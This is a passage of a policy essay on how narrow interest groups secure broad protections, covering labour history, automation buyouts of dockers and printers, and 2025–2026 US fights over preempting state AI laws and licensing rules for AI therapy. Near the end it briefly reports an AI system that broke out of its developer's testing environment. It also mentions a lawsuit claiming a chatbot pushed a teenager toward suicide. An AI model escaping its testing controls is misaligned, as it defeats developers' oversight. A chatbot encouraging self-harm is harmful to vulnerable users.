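The first condition separates the cases fairly well. Everyone in a building can use a fire exit, whoever campaigned for it, while a pension goes to a named person and a minimum wage covers only the workers the law lists. The Coal Act contained both kinds of protection. Its dust limit cleaned the air for every miner at the coalface, including those who had not gone on strike, while black lung benefits went only to claimants who could convince officials that they qualified. But cleaner air in a mine protects only the people who work there. The protections of 1970 and the FDA's new rules reached people outside the groups that campaigned for them because legislators and officials wrote them broadly, when they could have limited them to one industry or one disease.

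Needing allies seems to help, as the contrast with the veterans suggests, but whether an alliance helps outsiders depends on what the allies want. New York's reformers cared about illness in factories as well as fire, so they widened the investigation. Allies can also narrow a law, as in 1938, when supporters of a minimum wage needed southern votes and got a law that left out many of the South's poorest workers.

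Whether a protection was a statute does little to explain its success, because both failures were statutes and the FDA's changes were not. Enforcement by a public authority does matter, as a comparison with the garment workers' contracts shows. The more useful distinction is how the rule defines the people it covers. New York's laws applied to anyone who worked in a certain kind of building, and the parallel track applies to anyone with a certain kind of illness. The pension laws applied to people with a particular past, which nobody could acquire later.

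The fourth condition has the least support. Most of the 100,000 people who marched in mourning after the Triangle fire did not work in a locked factory, and television viewers who watched the smoke at Farmington were in no danger from a mine. They seem to have acted more from grief and anger than from fear for themselves. Disasters also often lead to little change. In 1907, an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 350 miners, over twice the Triangle death toll. Congress responded by creating a Bureau of Mines that, according to e-WV, came to put production ahead of safety. The Depression put nearly everyone at risk, yet the 1938 Act still had large gaps.

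A fifth condition fits several of the cases better. In New York, in the Labor Department and at the FDA, a narrow group's complaint reached officials who had broader responsibilities or plans. Elkus already thought that disease was a bigger problem than fire. Wirtz's department already wanted to regulate every workplace when he read about uranium miners. Bush's task force wanted faster approval of drugs in general. The campaigns added urgency to broad aims that others held, so a group that wants to protect everyone may need a broad proposal to exist before its own crisis arrives.

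### How much six cases can show

Six cases are too few to test five conditions, especially when the conditions come from the same cases. The selection is also biased. People remember the Triangle fire because New York changed its laws, but they rarely commemorate a trade that won only a contract. A fair test would take every group that organised against a similar loss and count how many won general protections. The proportion would probably be small. All six cases come from Britain or the United States, and historians still disagree about the causes of several of them.

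It is also too early to declare success when a law passes. In the summer of 1970 federal inspectors made about 20 coal mine inspections a week, according to Hechler, although the new Act required a weekly visit to each of 200 dangerous mines. Deaths rose from 203 in 1969 to 256 in 1970. They later fell steeply, to 16 in 2014, but black lung has returned, and miners now develop its most advanced form at the highest rates ever recorded, according to Smith's *Digging Our Own Graves* (2020). Smith partly blames the weakness of the union, since miners in southern West Virginia, once a union stronghold, now work without one. The dust limit remained law, but miners lost much of their power to insist that mines follow it.

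All six cases concern safety, working hours, income or access to medicine, and none was mainly about political influence. Inspectors can measure the dust in a mine or count the exits in a factory, but they have no similar way to check whether a legislature still listens to ordinary people. Parliament was also readier to give mill workers shorter hours than a say in government. It passed the Ten Hours Act only five years after rejecting a second mass petition from the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men.

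Some of the campaigns also increased or reduced people's influence as a side effect. ACT UP's members went from blocking the FDA's doors to sitting alongside its officials, according to POZ. The 1970 Act gave workers the right to call in a federal inspector, but Donnelly points out that they were expected to use that right instead of walking off the job. The kind of dispute that had once stopped the food trucks in Philadelphia now went to inspectors and review boards.

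## What happens to the public when the main losers are bought out?

Many of the general protections described so far exist because a group with a lot to lose fought for its own reasons. Firms can often end such a fight by paying the group. In an automation buyout, workers accept labour-saving technology in return for pay, job guarantees or pensions. The workers may end up no worse off, but other people harmed by the technology get nothing and lose their most determined ally. Legislators can do something similar by exempting the loudest group from a bill.

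### An $8 billion example

Suppose that automation would save firms $8 billion a year but cause both versions of the earlier $5 billion loss, costing 200,000 workers $25,000 each and 250 million adults $20 each. Some of the public's loss might arise because unions weaken and representatives then pay less attention to their poorer constituents. The total loss of $10 billion exceeds the saving by $2 billion, so the country would be better off without the automation.

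The firms only have to satisfy the workers, who can strike. They can cover the workers' $5 billion loss in full and keep $3 billion, so the deal goes ahead. A tougher union might get $32,500 for each worker instead of $25,000, but that money would come out of the firms' share and the public would still get nothing.

In principle the public could outbid the firms. The firms and workers together gain $3 billion from the deal, so they would drop it for slightly more than that. Split among 250 million adults, this comes to about $12 each, which is less than the $20 each would lose from the deal. But free riding would make the money very hard to collect.

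Lower prices might make up for part of the public's loss. If competition forced the firms to pass on all of their $3 billion to customers, the public would still be $2 billion worse off. If the public's loss were $1 billion instead of $5 billion, the automation would save more than it cost, and paying off the workers would be a fair way to share the gains.

Nobody has calculated the public's loss from the real agreements below, and some may well have left the public better off. But the agreements show who was paid and who had no part in the deal.

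### The West Coast docks

In the 1950s the International Longshore and Warehouse Union had a lot of control over how dockers worked on the American West Coast. Its rules limited the weight of a load, set the size of work gangs and sometimes made men handle the same cargo twice. Union leaders expected machinery to reduce the work anyway, so they decided to sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

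The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, bring in machines and stop hiring men they did not need. In return they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. A docker who retired with enough service could collect up to $7,920 on top of his pension, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971). The fund also guaranteed a minimum weekly wage if mechanisation cut a man's hours below 35, but not if a decline in trade did.

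The employers were also buying an end to stoppages. The men had to keep working during a dispute unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. If they stopped in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of their annual payment.

The fund paid only "present fully registered" dockers and clerks, "minus attrition", so the number of beneficiaries would shrink as men left. Below them were the "B men", who worked regularly but were not full union members, and casual workers hired by the day. Weir's *B Men and Automation* (1967) pointed out that these workers, and younger members who joined after 1960, helped move the cargo that paid for the fund but could not draw on it. B men paid dues but had no vote, and they did much of the heaviest work, in the ships' holds. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 of them from the waterfront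 after secret trials. Weir was a fierce opponent of the union's leadership, but the agreement's wording confirms that it left these men out.

The dockers never needed the wage guarantee. Shipments for the Vietnam War kept them busy, and in 1966 the union gave up the guarantee and shared out the money set aside for it at $1,223 per eligible member. It also signed a second agreement that added $34.5 million to the fund. Its leaders later admitted they had underestimated how quickly shipping containers would spread. The number of registered dockers, including B men, fell from 14,490 in 1960 to 12,277 in 1971, and hours of work fell by about a sixth over the decade.

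A strike over containers then closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. The settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and finally gave B men a guarantee too, of 18 hours, according to the bureau's *Wage Chronology* (1974). The dockers had sold their guarantee just before they needed it, an easy mistake when nobody knows how far a technology will go.

In 2019, the union appealed against a permit connected with automation at a Los Angeles terminal. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) argued in a letter to the port that the 1960 agreement and later contracts had already settled how employers could modernise. A union that has accepted payment to drop an objection will find it harder to raise the same objection on the public's behalf.

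### The East Coast docks

In New York, employers wanted to cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17. The International Longshoremen's Association, the East Coast union, agreed in 1965 in return for a guaranteed annual income. Every docker who worked at least 700 hours in the year to March 1966 would receive at least 1,600 hours' pay a year, even if there was less work. From 1969 the guarantee was 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year.

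The guarantee lasted longer than most of the jobs. Freeman (2000) reports in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a chapter of his history of working-class New York, that the port's docks had over 35,000 registered men in 1954, 21,600 in 1970 and about 8,000 in 1989. Those 8,000 moved 50 per cent more goods than the 35,000 had, about six and a half times as much each. Machines caused only part of the decline, because a public commission had been removing occasional workers from the register since the 1950s, and as late as 1966 containers carried just 3 per cent of the port's general cargo.

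The union also won container royalties, which are charges on containerised cargo that employers pay into funds for dockers. The royalties give dockers a share of the gains from the technology that replaced much of their work, and part of the money now pays for their health plan.

The current agreement, the *Master Contract* of the employers' alliance USMX, runs until September 2030. It covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The top basic wage rises from $39 an hour to $63, but new dockers started at $27 in 2024 and start at $30 from October 2026. They reach the top rate after four years if they work enough hours in each. In the contract's last year, a new docker will earn less than half the top rate.

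The International Longshoremen's Association reported its president's claim that the contract gave "full protection against automation". Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes more modest protection. Employers must add one job per semi-automated crane, including those already in use, but a terminal with these cranes still needs fewer people than one without them. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 of these cranes to its existing 116. The previous contract banned fully automated terminals (S&P Global, 2023), and the new settlement keeps earlier terms that it does not change.

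These terms do more for future dockers than the 1960 fund did. When a crane operator retires, somebody else can be hired for the job, and a ban on fully automated terminals protects jobs for people still in school. The terms also slow modernisation, and customers may bear some of the resulting loss.

### The New York printers

Until the 1970s, the printers who set type for New York's newspapers could effectively veto automation. They used that power in a strike that began in 1962 and stopped the papers from publishing for 114 days. In May 1974 the Daily News managed to publish without its printers, and their bargaining position collapsed.

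That summer the printers agreed to an eleven-year contract with the Daily News and the New York Times. It guaranteed lifetime jobs to 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The publishers also gave each printer six months' paid leave and offered a $2,500 bonus to those who retired. In return, the publishers could automate without limit and leave vacancies unfilled. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that the printers approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41.

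The Times printed its last issue set on Linotype machines in July 1978. Freeman writes that composing rooms became "ghost towns" within a few years and that the printers' union survived only by merging with the much larger communications workers' union.

Freeman calls it a "magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of printers and dockers kept their security and dignity while their trades nearly disappeared. The printers were in no position to ask for much more, since the Daily News had shown that it could manage without them. Freeman doubts that unions could have done more than modestly slow the decline of New York's manual trades. Many workers did not want their children to follow them into factories, and the city gained 321,500 jobs between 1955 and 1969, so people who never became dockers or printers could often find other work. If AI took over many kinds of work at once, future entrants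 would have fewer alternatives and would lose more.

But other newspaper workers also lost bargaining power. Automation let the publishers produce a newspaper even when most of their workers were on strike, which Freeman says opened the way for fierce attacks on the unions at the Daily News and the New York Post two decades later. Reporters, drivers and press operators had all relied to some extent on the printers' ability to stop the paper, but the publishers paid only the printers for giving it up.

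### The Treaty of Detroit

In May 1950 General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed a five-year contract that Fortune magazine named the Treaty of Detroit. The company agreed to pensions, half the cost of workers' health insurance, and pay that rose with prices, plus a further raise each year. The union accepted that the yearly raise depended on better machinery and methods, and agreed not to reopen the main terms during the contract. The contract covered several hundred thousand people, and other large manufacturers soon signed similar ones.

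The historian Nelson Lichtenstein argues that contracts like this gave well-organised workers a private welfare state and left them with less reason to fight for a public one. A car worker with company insurance had less to gain from a national scheme than an uninsured waitress, but the car worker had a union that could campaign for it. Jennifer Klein adds in *For All These Rights* (2003) that employers and insurers promoted private cover partly to head off public programmes.

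The timing makes it difficult to blame the contract for the failure of universal insurance in the 1940s. By 1950, doctors, Republicans and southern Democrats had largely defeated the national scheme that President Truman proposed in 1945. On this view, unions bargained for private insurance because they had lost the fight for public insurance. Alan Derickson's 1994 article on unions and health insurance describes industrial unions that kept campaigning for universal cover through much of the 1950s. Unions also backed Medicare, the public insurance for older people that Congress passed in 1965, and from 1968 the car workers' leader, Walter Reuther, led a new campaign for national insurance.

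The argument is more persuasive when applied to later decades. Jacob Hacker's *The Divided Welfare State* (2002) argues that private benefits created groups with a stake in resisting change. Once most workers had insurance through an employer, a national scheme threatened something they already had. Private deals probably made a general protection harder to win later, even if they did not defeat it the first time.

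Pensions had nearly the opposite effect. Several large companies had promised a total pension that included Social Security, so each increase in Social Security reduced what the company had to pay. This gave employers a reason to accept higher public benefits, and Congress raised them by about 77 per cent on average in August 1950.

A narrow settlement can also lead a union to oppose a wider protection. In 1959 African-American and Puerto Rican groups proposed a New York City minimum wage of $1.50 an hour, 50 cents above the federal rate. The garment workers' union had been holding down its wage demands to keep factories from leaving the city, and up to a fifth of its members earned less than $1.50. According to Freeman, its leaders manoeuvred to stop the proposal. The city council eventually passed it with the support of most other unions, but a court struck it down.

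### The musicians' recording ban

American musicians once made a deal that funded something the public could use. By the early 1940s, radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands. Most of the musicians who lost work were not the ones making the records, but both groups belonged to the American Federation of Musicians. In 1942 its president, James Petrillo, forbade members to make recordings.

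The record companies settled one by one in 1943 and 1944, agreeing to pay the union a royalty on each sale. The union spent the money on free live performances for the public, about $4.5 million of it between 1947 and 1949. A new labour law, the Taft-Hartley Act, stopped the royalties at the end of 1947, so Petrillo banned recording again in 1948 and won a similar fund with independent administrators.

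That fund's allocations grew from $900,000 in the 1950 financial year to $7.37 million in 1970. In 1969 it paid for 35,970 free performances and hired 396,700 musicians, though many were presumably the same people hired more than once. It paid both union and non-union musicians the union rate.

The union did this mainly for its members, who had lost live work, and the obvious remedy was to pay for more of it. Audiences benefited too, because anyone could listen to a free concert in a park, whether or not they belonged to a union. A clean air rule in a mine similarly protects everyone who works there.

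The arrangement was also vulnerable to opposition from the recording musicians whose work paid for it. They received none of the royalties directly, and some on the West Coast left the union in protest. In 1964 the union halved the payments for free concerts and gave the other half to the recording musicians. The fund still kept growing for some years because record sales were rising.

### The terms that leave people out

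Future entrants lose when a guarantee covers current workers, as the printers' did, rather than the jobs themselves, as with the extra crane jobs. A limit on how fast jobs may disappear falls between the two. A 1965 agreement covering nearly 300,000 American railway workers let companies cut up to 6 per cent of jobs a year by leaving vacancies unfilled, but at that rate half the jobs could go in about a decade. Some guarantees also expire. Dockers in Rotterdam accepted automation in 2016 in exchange for job guarantees that ran only into 2020 (Parker 2022, *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*).

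Eligibility rules for buyouts can leave out people with irregular work, who may be the first to lose it. The 1960 fund required full registration, and New York's income guarantee depended on hours worked in a particular year. If an AI company paid a professional association for its members' past work, a freelancer who had never joined could also be left out.

How the parties pay for the deal affects customers. A charge on each ton of cargo can raise the price of the goods shipped, although shipping by container may have saved far more than the charge adds. The East Coast wage increases, which are only part of that settlement, could add $4.95 billion to labour costs by 2030, according to a Journal of Commerce estimate published by S&P Global. The estimate assumes that hours of work keep growing 4.3 per cent a year, and it does not measure how much of the cost would reach shoppers.

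Citizens are not party to most of these contracts, because neither side needs their consent. A union could ask for part of the payment to go to a public purpose, as the musicians did, but its own members would then receive less. A law could instead charge firms for the public's share of the loss, whether or not the government paid the money out to citizens. In the $8 billion example, firms that had to pay $5 billion to the workers and $5 billion to the public would drop the automation.

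## Can exemptions for a few groups strip protection from everyone else?

Dockers and printers dropped their objections to automation in return for money. A legislator can instead offer a named group an exemption within a wider measure, known as a carve-out, which costs the government nothing. Since 2025, people who want a single American policy on AI have offered several carve-outs while seeking preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If performers and parents can keep the state laws they care about, they have less reason to defend the laws that protect job applicants or the general public.

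### A ten-year freeze

In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into its version of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans revised the ban so that only states that backed off regulating AI could receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was the ban's leading advocate.

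Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who openly opposed the freeze from the start. The freeze threatened her state's ELVIS Act on voices and likenesses. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise, a five-year freeze that would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images, voices and likenesses. In a statement quoted by Axios, Blackburn said the exemptions would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

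To be exempt, a state law had to concern one of the exempt subjects and also avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act would meet the first condition. But it restricts copying a voice, which AI does far more easily than any human impressionist, so a company could argue that it burdens AI disproportionately. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that many laws against harms from AI necessarily have this effect. If so, the exemptions would have protected mainly the laws that AI companies had least reason to oppose.

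No court interpreted the clause, and judges might have read "undue" more generously. But the uncertainty alone could have weakened the exemptions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected a flood of lawsuits and a new patchwork of rules as courts disagreed. A company that kept a case going for three years would have escaped the law for most of a five-year freeze.

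Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it, citing "problems with the language". She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, then proposed an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

### Why the Senate struck it

The margin makes the freeze look weaker than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, and he said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed in the deal. Jim Steyer, whose group Common Sense Media campaigned against the freeze, also thought it might have survived hours earlier. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so the four Republican critics and every Democrat would together have had 51 votes to remove the freeze, just enough. Without Blackburn they would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Nobody knows how the other senators would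 have voted, but her choice could plausibly have decided the outcome.

One explanation is therefore that an organised minority protected everyone. Music companies and performers wanted to save a law about voices, and their senator, Blackburn, saved state AI laws on every subject. This resembles Olson's case of a member with a large stake providing a good that others enjoy for free. But Blackburn first accepted a deal that protected performers and children and froze nearly all other state AI laws. The musicians' interest explains why she opposed the original freeze and why the compromise appealed to her. It explains her withdrawal only if she concluded that the exemptions would not work. If Cruz had removed the burden clause, she might have kept the deal, which would have saved the music industry's law but not most others.

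State officials had a broader interest. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*, counted 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who spoke out against the freeze. They stood to lose some of their own power, a concentrated loss, and they had staff, public platforms and allies in Congress. An exemption for one subject could not have made up for their loss, because the freeze would still have limited what they could do about all the others. The Republican governors had unusual influence because their party controlled the Senate. The officials' opposition explains why senators removed the entire freeze better than the musicians' opposition does. It does not explain the timing, since governors had been complaining for weeks when Blackburn made her deal.

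Child-safety campaigners also had reasons to reject the compromise. Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to lawmakers that the freeze would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Cantwell argued that the revised version would give social media companies a new shield against state regulation. The burden clause threatened laws protecting children just as it threatened laws protecting performers, so this drafting flaw gave both organised groups a reason to keep fighting alongside state officials.

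Blackburn was only a conditional ally of campaigners for states' rights. She defended the states' power to act "until" Congress passed national laws on children's safety, digital replicas and privacy, and she was willing to let those laws override the states. Her own account suggests that she objected to giving up state laws without getting national protections in return. The most likely explanation of the vote is that weak exemptions failed to separate her from a coalition that already included governors, parents and Democrats. This is some evidence that a group will refuse a weak exemption, but the Senate never tested whether performers and parents would have accepted a strong one.

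### The executive order and the four concerns

Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn to attach preemption to other legislation (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

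A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so the order also told two officials to recommend legislation that would do so. It promised this legislation would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had called these concerns the "four Cs": child safety, communities, creators and censorship.

The exemptions covered less than had been promised. Pfefferkorn notes in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* that the White House added a list of exempt subjects after a draft of the order leaked. The list covered state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, plus "other topics" to be decided later. It left out creators, even though they were one of the two groups whose support Cruz had been trying to win six months earlier. It also left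 out censorship, but that concern was mainly about restraining government rather than exempting state laws.

The exemptions also applied only to the recommended legislation, and nothing in the text stopped the task force from suing a state over a child-safety law. Pfefferkorn expected officials to avoid such cases anyway, because suing over child protection would look terrible and the government had too few staff to challenge everything. She thought they would focus on broad laws such as Colorado's, which required companies using AI in hiring, lending, housing or health care to guard against discrimination.

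Later events partly support her. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since the original law had not yet taken effect and already looked likely to be amended. But job applicants and borrowers in Colorado lost protections, and neither group had been offered an exemption.

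A Utah bill on AI safety failed even though it included protections for children. The bill, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, including plans to protect children who use popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leadership that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The White House may have objected only to the rules on powerful models, in which case a separate bill on children might have fared better.

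### Did the March 2026 framework keep the promise?

On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress take away states' power to regulate the development of AI, to penalise developers when somebody else breaks the law with their models, and to "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. According to Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, states would keep laws of "general applicability", zoning powers over AI infrastructure, and rules for their own agencies.

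The dispute over children is about the meaning of "general applicability", which in some legal contexts describes a law that covers an activity without singling it out. A ban on child sexual abuse images would qualify however the images were made. A law that required chatbots to respond safely to a suicidal teenager might not, because it applies only to AI. Kraus treats this as one possible reading and notes that it would conflict with the executive order, which spared child-safety laws without this qualification. Carson (2026), in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, treats the narrow reading as settled and concludes that the White House broke its word. Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

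The White House also proposed federal protections for children, including age checks, parental controls and features to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) defends this division of labour, arguing that age checks are hard to run state by state and that a national rule could raise standards everywhere. That is a fair point about age checks, but it doesn't address Carson's complaint that states could no longer require companies to test products for dangers to children before releasing them.

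Creators received less. The White House considered training AI on copyrighted work legal but left the question to the courts. It suggested that Congress "should consider" a system for collective licensing and a right against unauthorised digital replicas. Kraus points out that only these recommendations used that weaker wording. Carson objects that lawsuits favour rich companies over poorly paid artists. That is probably true of individual artists, but record labels and large publishers can afford to sue.

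People living near data centres did better, because states and towns would keep control of where companies build. The White House also asked Congress to ensure that data centres do not raise household electricity bills, following a voluntary pledge by seven technology companies. Carson argues that companies that pay for their data centres' own power would still not cover much of the cost of new transmission lines and fuel. Kraus adds that the exemption for decisions on "placement" may not cover other laws about data centres. A law on electricity prices like Oregon's could fall outside it.

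The framework offered much less to people outside the four concerns. It contained no privacy protections for adults, and its proposals on work were about training and studying the effects of AI. Nobody had promised workers an exemption from the ban on burdening lawful uses of AI, which could apply to California's new rules on automated dismissal. Those rules don't apply when a supervisor makes the judgement unaided, so a company could argue that they burden the use of AI for something a person may lawfully do.

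### A narrower bill

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft also included rules to prevent catastrophes. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the ban to get state measures struck down in court.

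The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only the largest AI projects reach. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The government could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting.

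According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would let states keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules on their own use of AI, and rules for the people and companies that use AI systems. California's law on automated dismissal would probably survive because it regulates employers who use software. The bill targets safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that resemble it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

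The table compares what the proposals offered different groups. The column for the executive order describes the legislation it called for, because the order itself could not override state law.

| Group or subject | Senate versions, June 2025 | Executive order, December 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Exempt, subject to the burden clause | Exempt | Exempt if the law is "generally applicable" | Exempt |
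| Performers and other creators | Names, voices and likenesses exempt, subject to the burden clause | Promise to respect copyright, but no exemption | No exemption; Congress to consider federal rights | Outside the three areas |
| People near data centres | None reported | Exempt, apart from general permitting reforms | Decisions on placement exempt | Outside the three areas |
| State agencies that use AI | In one draft, only buying rules that made adoption easier | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
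| Workers, job applicants and borrowers judged by software | None reported | None | None, apart from general laws | Exempt, through rules on those who use AI |
| Everyone exposed to a catastrophic accident or attack | None reported | None | None | Federal rules in place of state ones |

Child safety appears in every column, which suggests that supporters of preemption thought they could not win without it. Workers gained protection only when Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption itself. Unlike a carve-out, a narrower ban protects people without anyone having to demand an exemption for them.

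Alarm about dangers to everyone contributed to this narrowing, along with the exemptions for parents or performers. It gave legislators a reason to write rules about those dangers, much as alarm about the Triangle fire had in New York. Bullock describes a remarkable change in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, one sponsor cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. But the bill has not passed Congress, so it has not yet replaced any state protection with a federal one.

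### The case for one national rule

Preemption would not necessarily leave the public worse off. People in states without AI laws have no state protection to lose and would gain from national protection. AI companies usually offer the same model across the country, so a strict California law can affect Texans who had no vote on it. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

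Differing rules also have drawbacks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA president Matt Schruers points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He argues that small firms suffer most and may withdraw services from some states. If so, customers would bear a diffuse loss through higher prices or fewer products.

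The size of that loss is uncertain. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. A freeze without federal rules would also give nothing to people in states without AI rules.

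The exemptions fit poorly with the argument for uniform national rules. Age verification is one of the clearest examples of conflicting state rules, yet every proposal exempts child safety. Under the March framework, states could have lost protections against biased hiring software without any national standard to replace them. The exemptions reflect the political strength of the people who wanted them, which may have little to do with where a single national rule would help most.

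### Letting stronger state laws stand

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30. No group would need an exemption to keep a state law stronger than the federal one.

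It may be hard to tell which of two laws is stronger. Age checks protect children from harmful material and limits on data collection protect their privacy, but a federal floor doesn't settle which law should prevail when they conflict. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts. States could still go further, but if they saw little need to, a common standard might be possible.

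Floor preemption would also take away much of what companies stood to gain from the bill. Obernolte had presented the bill as a uniform national standard, and he had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, enough to pass a bill there, and 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if every member voted.

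## How do licensing and human-decision rules shield occupations from AI?

The White House's proposed ban on burdening lawful uses of AI could threaten state laws that reserve certain kinds of work for people. Many of these laws build on occupational licensing, which requires people to hold a state-approved qualification before doing certain work. Others are human-in-the-loop mandates, which require a person to make, review or supervise a decision that a machine could handle. How many jobs such a rule protects depends on which part of the work it reserves for people.

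### Reserving the work and the title

In August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless it is "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". Licensed therapists cannot let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions. They can use it for billing, scheduling and keeping notes, but the client must consent in writing before AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session. Because AI cannot hold the conversation, therapists must still spend the full session with each client.

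The state can fine anyone who breaks the law up to $10,000 per violation. The Act doesn't define a violation, so a company whose chatbot treats 1,000 residents could face a maximum fine of either $10,000 or $10 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 1806* (2025) lists Representative Bob Morgan and Senator Ram Villivalam as the lead sponsors.

Nevada combined a similar rule with a ban on giving AI professional titles. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), by Assemblymembers Jackson and Nadeem, forbids companies to suggest that an AI system is "a therapist, a clinical therapist, a counselor, a psychiatrist, a doctor" or anything similar. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. California passed a law on AI and health-care titles, AB 489, in October 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025).

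A title ban keeps companies from misleading people about who is treating them, but without a rule on the work itself, a company could sell the same conversations as a "wellness companion". Nevada therefore also bans AI systems "specifically programmed" to provide care that would count as professional treatment if a person gave it. That wording probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that someone confides in. The Illinois law has a similar gap, because it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

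Nevada's rule for schools is harder to avoid. It bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Pupils can still talk to a chatbot at home, but the school cannot cut staff costs by sending them to one.

### Requiring a professional's approval

Under California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may "deny or modify" a request for care on a health insurer's behalf on grounds of medical necessity, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The state's regulator can fine a health plan that breaks the rule, and a wilful breach is a crime. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill, and at one stage it had no opposition, according to the California Senate.

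The quoted sentence restricts refusals and changes, so an insurer could let software approve requests. That suits patients, who rarely need protection from approvals, but it means the law guarantees doctors only part of the reviewing work.

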